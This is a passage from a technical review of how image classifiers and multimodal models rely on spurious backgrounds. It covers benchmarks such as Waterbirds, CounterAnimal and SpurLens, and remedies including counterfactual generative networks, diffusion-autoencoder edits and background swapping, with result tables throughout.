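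Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL in this way in June 2026. SAM 3, a segmentation model, outlines whatever a text prompt names, and they took the class with the largest mask as its answer. Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, answers written questions about images, and they told it to ignore the background. They used Waterbirds and six versions of Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings.

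| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, all images | Spawrious, worst group (range over six versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% | 79.6% to 92.4% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% | 51.2% to 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 86.5% | 72.8% to 85.7% |

On Waterbirds, all three had lower worst-group accuracy than the 74.9% reached by an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the dataset. Qwen3-VL did much worse without the instruction.

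Roder and Schweighofer attribute CLIP's good results on Spawrious to the many dog pictures in its training data, where breeds aren't strongly tied to particular scenery. The class names may matter too, because "waterbird" refers to a setting, unlike "corgi". But CLIP can also fail when the names don't refer to a setting. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), it had to tell crabs from spiders and correctly identified only 42% of the spiders on beaches.

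A zero-shot model can have low worst-group accuracy without relying on backgrounds. For example, a model that always answered "landbird" would get 0% on waterbirds, whatever was behind them. Isolating the effect of the background requires comparing the same kind of bird on land and on water, which two sources make possible. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports accuracy on all four groups for OpenAI's released CLIP model. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) listed the species that count as waterbirds, then asked three multimodal language models whether the image contained one.

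| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 88.3% | 70.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

Every model scores 9 to 46 points lower when the background doesn't match the bird. The models are also biased toward one answer, "no" for LLaVA and "yes" for Llama. LLaVA missed four in ten waterbirds even on water, so its 13.2% score reflects both this bias and a strong effect of the background.

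CLIP's worst-group accuracy here is 70.1%, more than twice the 31.5% that Roder and Schweighofer found. They used a larger version of CLIP trained on different data, and zero-shot results can also depend on how the user words the classes. A single figure for CLIP on Waterbirds is therefore not very informative.

Hosseini and colleagues themselves put little weight on their Waterbirds results, because the models may fail on pasted images simply for looking unnatural.

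### Unedited photographs with unusual backgrounds

Real photographs avoid the problem of editing flaws. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a platform for sharing wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each species, they measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each type of background and kept the species if the accuracies differed by more than 5 points. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 animal classes with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

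The model they used for this selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table below gives averages over all the animals for this model and a few others. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| CLIP model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
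|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used for selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and more carefully filtered training data (such as DataComp) make CLIP more robust, whereas more data alone doesn't. This holds when robustness is measured by the drop in percentage points, but the ratio of error rates barely changes, and even the best models make nearly twice as many mistakes on the hard photographs. By this second measure, the better models are more accurate overall but no less sensitive to whatever separates the two groups.

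Wang and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on ImageNet have smaller drops than CLIP. But a CLIP model's failures determined which photographs went into the hard group, so the smaller drops don't show that ImageNet classifiers rely less on backgrounds in general. Wang and colleagues intended this bias and acknowledge it. It also explains why the model used for selection has the largest drop of the 21 CLIP models they tested.

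A more serious objection is that real photographs with different backgrounds also differ in other ways. The easy flamingos are in water and the hard ones are in the sky, so the hard ones are probably flying and differ in pose as well as background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Concept Regions Matter*. Their method divides an image into regions, blocks CLIP's access to one region at a time, and measures how much the predicted class's score falls. They count a mistake as background-driven if the regions that lower the score most when blocked lie outside the animal.

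By this count, backgrounds caused 6.2% of the mistakes on easy photographs and 7.3% on hard ones. The CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so mistakes caused by backgrounds affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. They account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most of the other mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

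However, the method may underestimate the influence of backgrounds. When two animals look alike, a little grass in the background could change the prediction even though the animal contributes most of the score. Agarwal and colleagues would count that mistake as a confusion between similar animals.

They then returned to edited images, which allow more control. For a new benchmark, COVAR, they took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy was an average of 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. This comparison lacks the same-class control of ImageNet-9, so the drop includes the effect of any damage from the editing. When Agarwal and colleagues asked people how well the edits had preserved the object,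 the average rating was 4.86 out of 5. That rules out obvious damage, but not subtle changes that human raters would miss and that could still affect a classifier.

### SpurLens and multimodal language models

SpurLens, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, searches for spurious features automatically in ordinary photographs. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 remove parts of the object and things that are hard to detect.
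2. An object detector scores every photograph for the presence of each suggested cue.
3. For each cue, the model under test answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present, once for the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and once for as many with the lowest.
4. The cue with the largest difference in "yes" answers becomes the result for that object.

The same procedure, applied to photographs without the object, measures how often a cue leads a model to report something that isn't there. These are the averages on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

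| Model | Object recognized, cue present | Object recognized, cue absent | False "yes", cue present | False "yes", cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Recognition falls by 10 to 20 points when the cue is absent. When an image contains the cue but not the object, false reports of the object become nearly five times as common for Llama-3.2 and more than seven times as common for the other models. The newest of these models, from February 2026, has only 9 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may do better.

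Taking the largest of up to 32 differences exaggerates the effect, because chance alone will make some differences larger than others. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and report that the differences are statistically significant, but they advise against using the figures to rank models. The detector seems reliable, since gaps based on human labels for 20 pairs of object and cue correlated with the automatic ones at 0.99. As with CounterAnimal, though, photographs without the usual cue may also show the object smaller or from an unusual angle.

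One of their experiments shows how much editing can distort such a test. They removed objects from COCO images by deleting the corresponding patches before the model processed them, then asked whether the object was there. Without the cue, Qwen2-VL wrongly answered "yes" for 15.1% of the edited images, compared with 1.8% of photographs that had never contained the object. With the cue, the rates were 35.3% and 13.5%. The cue still raised the error rate on edited images by 20 points, but a researcher who looked only at those images would have greatly overestimated how often the model reports objects that aren't there.

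### Whether the dependence can be removed

None of these scores measures how hard the model would be to correct. A model can fail the test and still have learned good features of the object. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks did badly on Waterbirds but well when the birds were shown on a plain grey background.

With multimodal language models, the easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. Hosseini and colleagues told three models which cue was the most misleading for each object. The recognition gap grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL and from 6.2 to 6.9 for LLaVA, but fell from 10.4 to 9.6 for Llama. Asking for a description of the image first reduced false reports, from 9.5% to 4.0% for Qwen2-VL when the cue was present. But Qwen2-VL also missed more real objects, and its accuracy without the cue fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. Roder and Schweighofer's instruction to ignore the background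 worked better, but they tested a different model and used pasted images.

Part of the problem lies in the vision encoder, which processes the image before any language is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the output of such an encoder and found an average gap of about 6 points, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model.

Retraining doesn't necessarily help either. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on photographs with and without the usual cues, and found that the models tended to have trouble with the same classes (an average correlation of 0.69). Training a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet made it noticeably less robust than zero-shot CLIP. The new layer could learn ImageNet's own correlations between objects and backgrounds.

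A direct test of reliance on backgrounds has to control the training data too. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) builds such a test from CounterAnimal by pairing animals that look alike, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens. In the training photographs, each species appears on only one background, for example one on snow and the other on grass. The test photographs swap the backgrounds, except for a held-out 20% of the photographs with the original backgrounds.

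## Experiments with generators that separate shape, texture and background

Training a classifier on edited images takes far more images than testing one, too many for anyone to check each cut-out by hand as Xiao and colleagues did for ImageNet-9. A generator that produces an object's shape, texture and background separately could supply as many images as needed, because it can combine any shape with any texture and any background. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built one for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has a separate network for each factor and a fixed formula that combines their outputs. In terms of the causal model described earlier, changing one network's output does not affect the other two.

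### How the generator builds an image

Each network receives a class label y and a vector of random noise u. The shape network outputs a mask m, the texture network an image f that shows the object's surface from edge to edge, and the background network an image b of the scenery without the object. The formula blends them at every pixel:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b.

In one of Sauer and Geiger's examples, the shape network receives the label "cottontail rabbit", the texture network "head cabbage" and the background network "valley". The shape network draws a rabbit with exaggerated features, and U2-Net, a pretrained network that outlines whatever stands out in a picture, converts the drawing into a mask. The texture network covers all 256 × 256 pixels with cabbage, and the background network produces a valley. The finished image shows cabbage where the mask is 1 and valley where it is 0. A pixel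 on the rabbit's edge with a mask value of 0.8 is 80% cabbage and 20% valley.

For a classifier that should go by shape, the correct label is "cottontail rabbit". Replacing the cabbage texture or the valley background preserves this label, but replacing the rabbit shape changes it. With 1,000 classes for each of the three factors, there are a billion combinations of labels, and sampling new noise produces new versions of each.

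The process starts from known noise, so there is nothing to infer by abduction. Each result is a counterfactual of another generated image, not of a real one. Changing the labels while holding the noise fixed produces matched sets of images. In tests on digits, classifiers did better with several label combinations per noise vector than with new noise for every image.

### Training the three networks

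ImageNet contains no examples of pure texture or of scenery with the object removed, so the three networks learn from BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet that generates images of a requested class. Sauer and Geiger started all three networks from BigGAN's weights and kept an unmodified BigGAN as a reference. During training, the reference and the three networks get the same noise and label, and the composite has to reproduce the reference image. The three networks get different labels only after training.

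Reproducing an image doesn't force the networks to divide the work, so each has a loss of its own:

| Part | What the loss rewards | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | A match with BigGAN's image | Compares pixels, and also features from a pretrained network |
| Shape | A sharp mask of reasonable size | Penalizes values between 0 and 1, and masks that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the image |
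| Texture | Object surface everywhere | Takes 36 patches of 15 × 15 pixels from where the mask is highest, arranges them in a grid, enlarges the grid to full size and compares its features with those of f |
| Background | No object | Runs U2-Net on b and penalizes anything that stands out |

The penalty on intermediate mask values is the entropy of each value m, −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m), which is 1 at m = 0.5 and 0 at m = 0 and m = 1. Sauer and Geiger's printed formula for the size penalty would push every mask towards a size of exactly 10%, but the range of 10% to 90% in their text fits the masks they report much better. The background loss works because BigGAN can already generate objects in realistic scenery, so the background network only has to unlearn the object. The object shrinks during training and finally disappears.

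The method therefore needs no masks for ImageNet, but it depends on U2-Net, a network trained on 10,553 images to find objects. For handwritten digits, Sauer and Geiger used no pretrained networks. A second texture network supplies the background, and a layer that shuffles patches of its input keeps the digit's outline out of the texture.

### What happens when a loss is missing

To test whether every loss is necessary, Sauer and Geiger left out one at a time and tracked the average mask value and the Inception score, which uses a pretrained classifier to rate how recognizable and varied generated images are. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, repeated the experiment.

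| Loss left out | Inception score | Average mask | Inception score, repeated | Average mask, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 | 156.1 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 | 100.8 | 0.3 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 | 186.5 | 0.4 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 | 200.9 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 0.4 |

Without the texture loss, the texture network can keep producing complete BigGAN images, including the background. A mask of 1 everywhere then copies that image into the composite, which matches the reference perfectly even though the networks have separated nothing. Without the background loss, the background network produces the complete image and the mask falls towards 0. Sauer and Geiger call this *mask collapse*. In their runs, the average mask stopped at 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, the limits set by the penalty on mask size.

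The collapsed generators had the best Inception scores, close to BigGAN's 202.9, so realistic images are not evidence that a generator has separated shape, texture and background.

The average mask value isn't reliable evidence either. When Bagad and colleagues left out the texture loss, the average stayed at a normal-looking 0.4, but the textures contained pieces of background.

### Flaws in the finished generator

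The generator makes mistakes even with all its losses. If the object is small, such as a bird high in the sky, the patches for the texture loss include its surroundings, so the "bird" texture is largely sky. U2-Net sometimes includes things that don't belong to the class, such as parts of trees in an elephant picture. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, found classes, among them cliff dwellings and American chameleons, where texture and background had blended so thoroughly that the image showed no object, even though it kept the object's label.

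Traces of the original object, such as a dog's snout, can also remain in the background. Sauer and Geiger consider this harmless because the new object will cover them, but it may not if it is smaller or sits elsewhere. A better reason is that the labels for shape and background are drawn independently, so a leftover snout gives no information about the new object's shape.

The formula also assumes one object in front of one background. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that this fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images, which may have no clear foreground.

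Sauer and Geiger judged the separation mainly by looking at images and by training classifiers on them. Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, proposed measuring it in the generator itself. The first of their two measures is based on how much the inputs behind different factors overlap. If the background depends on inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the texture on inputs 3 and 4, they share one input out of four, and the score for this pair is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Sauer and Geiger's generator should score well by design, since each network has its own noise and label, but the score wouldn't reveal that the bird texture contains sky. The second measure is better suited to detecting that problem because it uses the generated images. It compares how much a factor changes when its own inputs change with how much it changes when all the others do.

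### Digits with known factors

Handwritten digits allow a clean test because the experimenter decides which factors are correlated. Sauer and Geiger used three versions of a digit dataset. In the first, each digit class has its own colour. The second adds a background colour for each class. In the third, Wildlife MNIST, each class has its own striped texture for the digit and its own veined texture for the background. In the test images, colours and textures are random, and only the shape matches the label.

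| Trained on, or with | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original images and ordinary GAN images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Learning not to learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Invariant risk minimization, 2 environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization, 5 environments | not reported | 78.9% | 76.8% |
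| Original images and counterfactuals | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

On Wildlife MNIST, the ordinary classifier is right about one time in ten, as a rule based only on texture would be. Counterfactuals raise its accuracy by 75.6 points. Neither the extra images nor the use of synthetic data explains this gain, because the GAN's images (second row) are also new and synthetic but add only 0.3 points. The GAN's images repeat the original pairing of digit and texture, so the counterfactuals' new combinations must be responsible for nearly all of the gain.

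Two of the other methods reuse existing images. *Learning not to learn* penalizes features that reveal the colour. *Invariant risk minimization* trains a predictor to work equally well across several training sets, or environments, in which the strength of the correlation varies. Its results came close to those of the counterfactuals only with five environments, in which the correlation ranged from 90% to 100%, so some of its training digits had the "wrong" texture. The counterfactual generator's training data contained no such digits, so reweighting would have had no examples to give more weight.

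Instead, someone has to decide that shape is the factor that counts. Sauer and Geiger tried to avoid this on the digits with coloured backgrounds. They trained three classifiers, one each for shape, digit colour and background colour, and tested them in environments with correlations of 90%, 95% and 100%. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85% in all three, whereas the digit-colour classifier's rose from 58.7% to 65.1% and the background classifier's from 82.5% to 90.2%. The procedure keeps the factor whose accuracy is stable, which here is shape. The background classifier was the most accurate in two of the environments, so choosing by accuracy would have picked the shortcut. This procedure again requires data in which the correlation varies.

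The two reproductions confirm a large improvement on digits, but not its exact size. Both used the generators that Sauer and Geiger released, and Ankit and colleagues also trained their own.

| Source of the counterfactuals | Real digits added | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released generator (Bagad and colleagues) | Yes | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
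| Released generator (Bagad and colleagues) | No | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Released generator (Ankit and colleagues) | Yes | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Released generator (Ankit and colleagues) | No | 92.7% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
| Retrained generator (Ankit and colleagues) | Yes | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |
| Retrained generator (Ankit and colleagues) | No | 43.9% | 87.9% | 75.3% |

Adding the real digits restores part of the old correlation, which might explain the drop from 81.4% to 62.8%. However, Ankit and colleagues saw a small rise under the same conditions. The published description includes the real digits, while the released code uses only generated ones.

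Retraining worked less well. Bagad and colleagues found that many of the digit masks turned into a black disc with a white border and never recovered. The more classes this affected, the worse the classifier became. They fixed this by penalising mask values within three pixels of the edge, which brought average accuracy on coloured digits to 89.8%.

### Shape and texture on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger took a ResNet-50 already trained on the dataset and gave it three final layers, or heads, on top of the shared lower layers. On a generated image, each head had to predict a different label: "cottontail rabbit", "head cabbage" and "valley" in the example above. On a real photograph, the network was scored on the average of the three outputs. Each batch of 512 images was half real and half generated.

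*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) introduced Stylized ImageNet, the older way to vary texture. The method repaints every photograph in the style of a painting, so that the outlines remain but the texture no longer indicates the class. It needs no masks or class-specific generator, but it changes the object and background together.

Both methods can be compared on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Shape bias* measures how often a classifier's answer follows the shape rather than the texture.

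| Trained on | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.39% | 76.13% | 92.86% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 81.37% | 60.18% | 82.62% |
| Both | 34.65% | 74.59% | 90.03% |
| ImageNet and counterfactuals, shape head | 54.82% | 73.98% (all heads together) | 91.71% (all heads together) |
| ImageNet and counterfactuals, texture head | 16.67% | | |
| ImageNet and counterfactuals, background head | 22.89% | | |

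(Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most probable.)

The heads clearly learned to use different factors. But the 54.82% shape bias is for the shape head alone, while the 73.98% accuracy is for the average of all three heads, including one trained to rely on texture and another on background. Sauer and Geiger don't report the shape head's own accuracy on photographs. The classifier trained on both ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet has a lower shape bias (34.65%), but this and its 74.59% accuracy were measured on the same classifier.

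The table also has no row for the equivalent of the control that made the digit results convincing, which would be a network trained on ImageNet plus the same number of ordinary BigGAN images. The 2.15-point drop in top-1 accuracy could therefore come from giving up texture and background cues or from training on synthetic images. Sauer and Geiger say that their images aren't good enough to improve performance on ImageNet.

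### Backgrounds on ImageNet-9

On ImageNet-9, the counterfactuals cut the background gap by more than half, from 7.3 to 3.3 points.

| Trained on | Original images | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet | 94.7% | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
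| ImageNet and counterfactuals | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Subset of ImageNet and counterfactuals (Bagad and colleagues) | 86.8% | 73.2% | 68.3% | 4.9 |

Stylizing the images does nothing for the gap, as one would expect of a method that leaves a painted bird beside a painted lake.

Counterfactuals narrow the gap between accuracy with same-class backgrounds and accuracy with random backgrounds by 4.0 points. Most of this, 2.8 points, comes from lower accuracy with same-class backgrounds, which falls from 86.2% to 83.4%. The other 1.2 points come from higher accuracy with random backgrounds, which rises from 78.9% to 80.1%, or about 49 more correct answers on 4,050 test images. Xiao and colleagues measured 76.3% with random backgrounds for another ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 2.6 points below the baseline here, so two ordinary networks can differ by more than the 1.2 points gained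 with counterfactuals.

The 1.2 points may underestimate how much less the new network relies on backgrounds. If training on synthetic images lowers accuracy everywhere, they are what remains after that loss. Estimating that loss would require the missing BigGAN control.

### Reproductions on ImageNet

Neither reproduction had the computing power for all of ImageNet, so both trained their classifiers on a subset of about 35,000 images from the same 1,000 classes. Bagad and colleagues obtained a shape bias of 49.1% for the shape head, 20.5% for the texture head and 25.7% for the background head, the same ranking as in the original. They also regard their background gap, the 4.9-point difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds, as support, but they had no ordinary network fine-tuned on the same subset for comparison. Their network is less accurate than the ordinary ImageNet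 network by 13.0 points with same-class backgrounds and 10.6 points with random ones, so its gap is smaller only because it loses more accuracy with same-class backgrounds.

They also tested their classifier on three other sets of unusual images, again against an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images of the subset | 75.6% | 56.8% |
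| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen for their difficulty) | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 11.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 19.2% | 17.2% |

The fine-tuned network does worse on all of them. Fine-tuning on so few images probably explains much of this, since accuracy also fell on ordinary photographs, by a quarter. On stylized images it fell by only a tenth, which fits a shift from texture to shape. But accuracy on sketches halved, which doesn't fit such a shift, because sketches have hardly any texture and a network that relies on shape should handle them relatively well.

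Ankit and colleagues found no effect on shape bias, which was 48.1% for their ordinary network and 47.0% for the shape head. Their classifier reached 90.3% accuracy on its training images but only 11.4% on test images, compared with 73.1% for the ordinary network. Their set-up may have been faulty, because even the ordinary network scored only 17.3% on ImageNet-9, where Sauer and Geiger's scored 95.6%. These results are weak evidence against the method, but the ImageNet claims still lack full independent confirmation.

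### Editing directions in a feature space

*Disentangled diffusion autoencoders*, from 2026, separate images in another way. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, introduced them, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, extended them in October. The method has no masks and no fixed set of factors. A *dictionary* supplies directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the feature space of a pretrained model such as CLIP. An edit moves an image's features z along one direction,

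z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) vₖ,

where cₖ is the image's current position along direction k and c′ₖ is the new one, set in the October version to the highest or lowest value found in a validation set. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image. It reuses noise recovered from the original photograph, which preserves much of the pose and layout. Unlike Sauer and Geiger's generator, this method edits real photographs and includes an abduction step.

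The dictionary of directions determines what the method separates. If attributes such as hair colour and sex in portraits are labelled, researchers can fit the directions to them. Without labels, the directions can come from a statistical decomposition of the features and may not correspond to anything a person would name.

To repair a classifier, Bender and colleagues generate image edits that flip its prediction and have a *teacher* judge each one. Suppose an edit makes a dark-haired man look more feminine, and the prediction changes to "blond". If his hair is still dark, the edit changed only a spurious factor, and they add the image to the training set with its original label. If his hair turned blond, they discard the edit. They then train the classifier further on the enlarged set.

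The January paper compares several remedies on two tasks by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for all groups. In "Squares", an artificial task, the brightness of a small square determines the label and the background's brightness is the spurious feature. In the portraits, the label is blond hair and the spurious feature is sex. In both tasks, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of training images.

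| Method | Squares | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 51.1% | 74.3% |
| GroupDRO | 61.3% | 73.0% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 77.5% |
| Edits from the diffusion autoencoder | 91.9% | 78.3% |

The advantage on the squares is large. On the portraits, the edits beat DFR by 0.8 points on 1,000 test images, a difference that could be due to chance. The October version improved the step that recovers the noise and repeated the training four times. It reports that the edits removed 77.0% of the remaining error on the squares and 35.5% on the portraits. By the same measure, DFR's result in the table above is 12.5% on the portraits.

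The result most relevant to backgrounds comes from distinguishing crocodiles from lizards in NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by setting. Edits that replaced rocks with grass behind an unchanged lizard helped raise average group accuracy from 57% to 64%, a 16.3% reduction in error. An earlier paper's results for GroupDRO and DFR on this task correspond to reductions of 5.4% and 0%. On microscope slides where the hospital predicted the tumour label in every training image, leaving no exceptions to reweight, the edits reduced error by 35% (± 10 percentage points).

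These comparisons favour the edits because the teacher in most of the experiments was another classifier, trained on data without the spurious correlation, so the method had knowledge that GroupDRO and DFR lacked. When a person judged whole directions instead of single images, the share of error removed stayed at about 80% on the squares but fell from 32.7% to 20.9% on the portraits. The portrait dictionary also came from labelled attributes, including the one that defines the groups. All these figures are averages over groups, so they could improve even if accuracy on the worst group did not.

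On ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a person as the teacher, the method revealed that a classifier for freight and passenger cars relied partly on railway tracks. Correcting this raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. But only 28 of the test images showed freight cars with tracks, and a changed prediction on one of them shifts the average by 0.9 points. Many of the edits also recomposed the whole scene instead of just adding or removing rails.

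## Training on swapped backgrounds, tested on composite images

An edit that redraws a whole photograph can change more than the intended factor. Background swapping limits this risk by copying the object's pixels from one real photograph and taking the background from another. Roder and Schweighofer set out the general procedure. The preparation consists of three steps for every training image x:

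1. A detector finds the object and produces a mask m.
2. The mask cuts out the object, x ⊙ m, which goes into a store of objects together with its label.
3. A generator fills the hole in what remains, x ⊙ (1 − m), and the result goes into a store of backgrounds.

During training, each new image combines a random object with a background b that does not depend on the object's label:

x̃ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b.

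The classifier learns to predict the object's label from x̃. Once trained, it classifies ordinary photographs without masks. Cutting out the object at test time would also remove the background, but every prediction would then depend on the detector and require more computation.

Three versions of the idea differ mainly in how they find the object.

| Version | Source of the masks | What replaces removed pixels | What it trains |
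|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* | People | Noise, shuffled pixels, scenery or a GAN's output | The whole network, on original and edited images |
| Decompose-and-Compose (2024) | The attention of an ordinarily trained network | Another image's background, with gaps in a plain colour | The last layer, on original and edited images |
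| AutoBackSwap (2026) | A detector trained on 287 roughly labelled images | Another image's background, with the hole filled by a GAN | The whole network, on edited images only |

### Human masks and two kinds of counterfactual

Chang and colleagues add two edited versions of each training image. The label-preserving version keeps the object and replaces the background, for example with noise or with the background's own pixels in random order. The label-changing version keeps the background and removes the object. Since no class is called "empty lake", they simply train the network to give the old label y a low probability. The total loss for one image is

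−log P(y | original) − log P(y | new background) − log(1 − P(y | object removed)).

With only two classes, lowering the probability of "waterbird" is the same as raising that of "landbird", so a lake scene with the bird removed counts as an example of a landbird. As with swapped birds, both labels then occur equally often with each background, so the background alone doesn't predict the label. But a network could still learn a more complicated shortcut, predicting the class that matches the background when a bird is present and the other class when there is none.

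Chang and colleagues tested the network separately on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

| Images added to the originals | Matching background | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Background replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Object removed, hole filled with shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Object removed, hole filled with noise | 98.1% | 73.2% |
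| Object removed, hole filled with copied scenery | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| Object removed, hole filled with grey | 96.0% | 81.9% |
| Object removed, hole filled by a GAN | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| GAN-filled removals and noise backgrounds | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Using both kinds of counterfactual reduced the error on mismatched images from 23.9% to 10.4%. This error rate combines the two minority groups, and about 78% of their images are landbirds, so the error on waterbirds over land could be higher.

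For removed objects, the GAN beat the cruder fills by 4 to 14 points. A likely reason is that a patch of noise shows that something was removed. The network can then learn that noise means "not this label" without changing how it responds to a lake.

On ImageNet-9, the best pair of edits, removing objects and shuffling backgrounds, raised accuracy with random-class backgrounds from 51.5% to 58.2% and narrowed the background gap from 19.5 to 13.3 points. When the next class's background replaced the original one, the ordinary network's probability for that class rose by 10.1 points. Training with removed objects reduced this rise to 7.4 points, and training with shuffled backgrounds reduced it only to 9.2. Shuffled backgrounds gave higher accuracy than removed objects (57.1% against 53.3% on random-class backgrounds) and also helped on unaltered photographs, so much of their benefit seems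 to come from better recognition of the objects. Chang and colleagues left real swapped backgrounds out of this comparison because the test images are made the same way, which they considered an unfair advantage.

The gains were small on real photographs from wildlife cameras at locations absent from the training set. The area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking, rose from 70.2% to 70.8% with swapped backgrounds and to 72.3% with both kinds of counterfactual combined. Repeated runs varied by one to two points.

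Chang and colleagues also tried directly penalizing the network for being sensitive to pixels outside the object. Adding this penalty to training with both kinds of counterfactual raised accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds images by another point, to 90.6%. A much stronger penalty, used alone, lowered that accuracy from 76.1% to 72.4%, even though it made the network's attention overlap more with the bird.

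### Masks from the network's own attention

In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) create masks without human annotation. They train a network in the ordinary way and compute an *attribution map* for each image, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. Then they hide the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, and so on, and record the loss each time. The loss changes little while the hidden pixels are unimportant and rises steeply once they include the region the network uses. They use the bend in the loss curve to set the size of the mask.

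From each batch, they pick the images with the lowest loss, most of which belong to the majority groups, and combine each with an image of another class. For example, they place a waterbird cut from a lake scene onto the forest background of a landbird image. Where the landbird would still be visible, they paint over it in the batch's average colour. They then retrain only the last layer, on the originals and the new combinations. On Waterbirds, the best setting gave the combinations ten times the weight of the originals, which would reverse the correlation between bird and background if every cut-out were clean.

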